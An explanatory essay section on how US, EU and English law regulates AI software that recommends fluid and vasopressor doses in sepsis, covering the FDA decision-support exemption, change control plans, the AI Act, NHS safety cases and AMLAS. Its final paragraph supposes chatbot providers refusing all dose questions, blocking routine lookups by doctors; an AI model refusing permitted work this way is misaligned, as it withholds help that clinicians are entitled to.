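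Earlier signals reduce the delay in detecting harm. The blood-pressure trigger in the worked example could detect a doubling after about six months, by which time roughly eight extra patients would have spent an hour with very low pressure. But blood pressure is a proxy outcome, and mortality could rise even if it stayed normal. Monitoring therefore cannot replace hard limits and a randomised trial, which can prevent some harm before the system reaches more hospitals.

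## What do regulators accept in place of a specification?

Before a hospital can begin a staged release, the developer usually needs legal permission to supply the software. Medical-device law requires the manufacturer to state an intended purpose (called "intended use" in US law) and supply evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed when used for that purpose. It does not require a full statement of correct behaviour.

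A sepsis adviser's intended purpose might be "to advise intensive-care doctors on fluid and vasopressor doses for adults with septic shock". This specifies the patients, the users and the use, so it rules out children, paramedics and automatic control of a pump. It does not specify which dose is right, so two systems with the same intended purpose could recommend different doses for the same patient.

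US regulations consider a medical device safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can apply these tests without knowing the best dose for any patient, much as it does with drugs. But a system could pass both tests and still harm a minority of patients.

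Manufacturers write the intended purpose themselves, so they have some control over how much evidence they need. A narrower purpose is a smaller claim and easier to test. However, a manufacturer may also be able to take a product out of regulation by describing or displaying its advice differently.

### Which treatment software the FDA leaves alone

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. It is not legally binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

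1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as repeated readings from a monitor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

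A system like the AI Clinician would probably fail three of the criteria. It uses repeated vital signs, and the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. It recommends one pair of doses, which the FDA would probably consider a specific treatment directive. It also advises on urgent decisions. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

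Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device. But the FDA's examples of software that can go unregulated include a program much like the dosing adviser. It reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and recommends several options for intravenous fluids, to keep the patient hydrated and prevent acidosis (too much acid in the blood). To go unregulated, the program must let the doctor review the basis for its advice. The best fluid for such a patient may be no easier to specify than the best dose in sepsis. The legal differences between the two products are the type of data, the number of options and the time available.

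Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. A developer of sepsis treatment software could hardly use this exception, because experts do not agree that only one dose is appropriate.

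The developer could instead show a ranked list of doses, since the agency accepts prioritised lists under the third criterion. That would make little difference to safety if the policy stayed the same and doctors usually chose the first dose. The adviser would still be a device because its decisions are urgent, which is a better reason for regulating it. The fourth criterion also has a weakness, because it depends on doctors using the information they receive about a recommendation, and in the eye-tracking study they seem to have rejected strange doses without investigating the reasons for them.

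Manufacturers have also lost some general advice about evidence. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The decision-support guidance of 29 January still cites the withdrawn guidance and links to the version published by an international forum of regulators.

### Approving changes in advance

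Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could create. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, reports that official guidance on how the European Union's device and AI laws apply together also covers predetermined changes.

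Such a plan suits software that reads mammograms. The manufacturer could promise to release a retrained version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the current version in a fixed set of images, with no more false alarms. A developer of software for sepsis treatment has no equivalent test. It could promise that the hard limits will still hold and that the new version will recommend a different dose from the current one in fewer than, say, 2% of past decisions. That promise would allow small repairs, but a major improvement would need new clinical evidence.

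### Two laws for one device in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm its advice could do. Software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as vasopressor dosing could. An organisation authorised by a government to check devices, called a notified body, then reviews the evidence, which for this class normally includes a clinical investigation in patients.

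The AI Act applies as well. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's analysis, explains that an AI device is automatically high-risk if device law requires a notified body to check it. Its manufacturer then has further duties, including data governance, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

These duties do not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

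Industry associations wanted device law to be the only route to compliance, but Taylor Wessing reports that legislators refused. The European Commission can still limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 it also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, so the arrangement could change again before 2028.

The accuracy requirement will be hard to apply to software that recommends doses. A company whose software reads mammograms can report how many cancers it misses, but a developer of sepsis software would first have to decide what accuracy means. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for amending the Act. Standards could require developers to report the same measures, but could not establish which dose was right.

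The Omnibus also gives the provider's wording more weight when AI is a component of another product. EU law now treats a component as having a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Software meant only to optimise performance does not qualify. However, a pump manufacturer could not avoid the high-risk rules just by describing a dosing feature as optimisation. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, another law firm's analysis, points out that realistic failure modes can also make a component high-risk. The new definition does not help a stand-alone sepsis adviser, because it is a medical device in its own right.

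### England's clinical safety case

Great Britain's own device regulations, enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also start from the manufacturer's intended purpose. In 2021 the MHRA began a programme to adapt the regulations to software and AI. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use, and in September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

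England also has two NHS standards that require a clinical safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Manufacturers and user organisations must each identify hazards to patients, reduce the risks to an acceptable level, document the work and appoint a clinical safety officer.

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory but thought the arrangements for checking compliance were too weak. A public consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

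The standards have less legal force than some official advice suggests. According to the review, health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes DCB0129 as "legally required". Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards.

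Whether the standards apply can depend on where a hospital installs the software. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that they cover a software device that is part of a health IT system, but not a stand-alone one. A sepsis adviser inside the electronic patient record therefore needs a clinical safety case, while the same adviser on a separate computer does not. A stand-alone adviser may avoid some hazards, such as faults in the connection to the record, but the doses it recommends could be just as harmful.

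### One sepsis adviser in the United States and England

Suppose a company wants to sell software that recommends one fluid dose and one vasopressor dose every four hours. Hospitals in England would use it inside the electronic patient record.

| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Why rules apply | It fails the exemption for decision support | It has a medical purpose and is part of a health IT system |
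| Evidence of benefit | Clinical evidence that benefits outweigh risks in the intended use | Clinical evidence under device law; the NHS standards are mainly about risk |
| Evidence about hazards | The manufacturer's risk-management file | A similar file for device law, plus a hazard log and clinical safety case |
| What the hospital receives | Instructions and warnings about remaining risks | The same, plus the manufacturer's clinical safety case report |
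| What the hospital must add | FDA authorisation requires no local safety case | Its own assessment of local risks under DCB0160 |

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, requires manufacturers to disclose the remaining risks but lets them keep their analysis private, as Shahidipour explains. DCB0129 requires them to give the hospital the safety case report. This difference matters most after a hospital has bought the adviser. A hospital that measures lactate less often than the hospitals in the training data could use the report to check whether the manufacturer had assumed frequent tests.

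The NHS standards do less to establish whether the doses are good. A company could write a convincing safety case about wrong units, missing data and patient mix-ups, and still have little evidence on how its advice affects survival. Device law in either country is more likely to make the company produce that evidence, especially for a new kind of product. Neither country's law sets a fixed mortality margin for the adviser to meet, so the company and its reviewers would have to decide how much extra risk, if any, was acceptable.

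### How AMLAS fitted manufacturers' practice

The NHS standards require a safety case but not a particular method for the learned component. Manufacturers could use AMLAS, the six-stage method from York. The two manufacturers in the 2022 review by Laher and colleagues each discussed AMLAS in three one-hour workshops.

Much of it matched what they already did. Both accepted that engineers should assess the whole system before the learned component, and both compared several models and tested them on data held back from training. The mammogram company also tested its model at each new hospital, recalibrated it if necessary and froze it during use. The company was preparing a technical file for device law and a safety case for DCB0129 at the same time.

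Other parts of AMLAS fitted less well. Neither company set explicit safety requirements for its data or used a log of model development as safety evidence. They thought software should keep most of the logs that AMLAS requires. One warned that engineers might see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job, and that separate verification data can be hard to obtain. Laher and colleagues also found that AMLAS doesn't adequately cover the hospital's role or monitoring after deployment.

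The review team concluded that AMLAS is suitable for healthcare if it comes with extra guidance. Their conclusion needs some caution because the team included staff from York and two health-technology companies, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the work. It is also weak evidence about treatment advice. The company that predicts unplanned care had a target of missing no cases involving extreme events such as death, but a developer of sepsis treatment software has no comparable way to count wrong doses.

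The extra guidance followed in NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It adds several things to AMLAS:

- a choice of methods for finding hazards, including the guideword method that Jia and colleagues used for vasopressors
- the points at which clinicians should take part, such as writing requirements, checking data and testing the system in practice
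- a safety requirement for data drift, which is a change in the incoming data after training
- an agreement between manufacturer and hospital about who monitors the model and who manages changes
- an explicit statement of intended use and its limits, so that people do not gradually extend what the system does

NHS Digital recommends setting requirements for "soft constraints" such as trust and explainability, though it acknowledges that people define these terms differently. It also warns that good average performance can hide poor performance on rare conditions.

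These additions would improve a sepsis safety case, but they do not supply the missing specification, because engineers still have to establish the system's safety requirements before they apply AMLAS. The supplement's explicitly non-prescriptive list of where to involve clinicians leaves out model verification. Leaving clinicians out of that step would be a mistake for a dosing system, because testers would have no known correct doses to check against and would need clinicians to judge whether an unusual recommendation was dangerous.

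### Treatment advice without a medical purpose

A doctor can type a patient's blood pressure and lactate into a general-purpose chatbot and ask how much noradrenaline to give. The answer may look just like a dosing adviser's recommendation. But if the chatbot's developer has stated no medical purpose, the chatbot might not need the clinical evidence that the adviser would need before going on sale.

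The MHRA said in a March 2023 blog post that a large language model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is meant only for general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted or directed towards medical purposes probably is one. On this view, the language-model policy that Pei and colleagues built for sepsis would count as a device if they put it on the market. A general model that a company configured to recommend doses inside a hospital's record system probably would too.

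The US FDA illustrates its decision-support guidance with software that has a defined medical function. A chatbot's advice on noradrenaline would fail the fourth criterion for exemption because the decision is urgent, and advice to patients does not qualify for the exemption. But the criteria only exempt products that might otherwise be devices, so failing them does not give a chatbot a medical purpose. The agency can judge a product's purpose from its advertising and design as well as its official description. A company that advertised its chatbot for treating septic shock could not avoid regulation just by adding a disclaimer. The FDA's digital-health advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025, but both meetings were about medical devices.

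The EU's AI Act uses a different test for another kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, it will ban certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying that its system has a general purpose.

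A similar test for treatment advice could work for dangers everyone recognises, such as a tenfold overdose of noradrenaline. Providers could test for these and block them. The test would not work for ordinary doses, because neither the provider nor the regulator could say which answers the safeguards should prevent. Providers might respond by refusing all questions about doses, which would also stop a doctor from looking up the usual starting dose of an unfamiliar drug.
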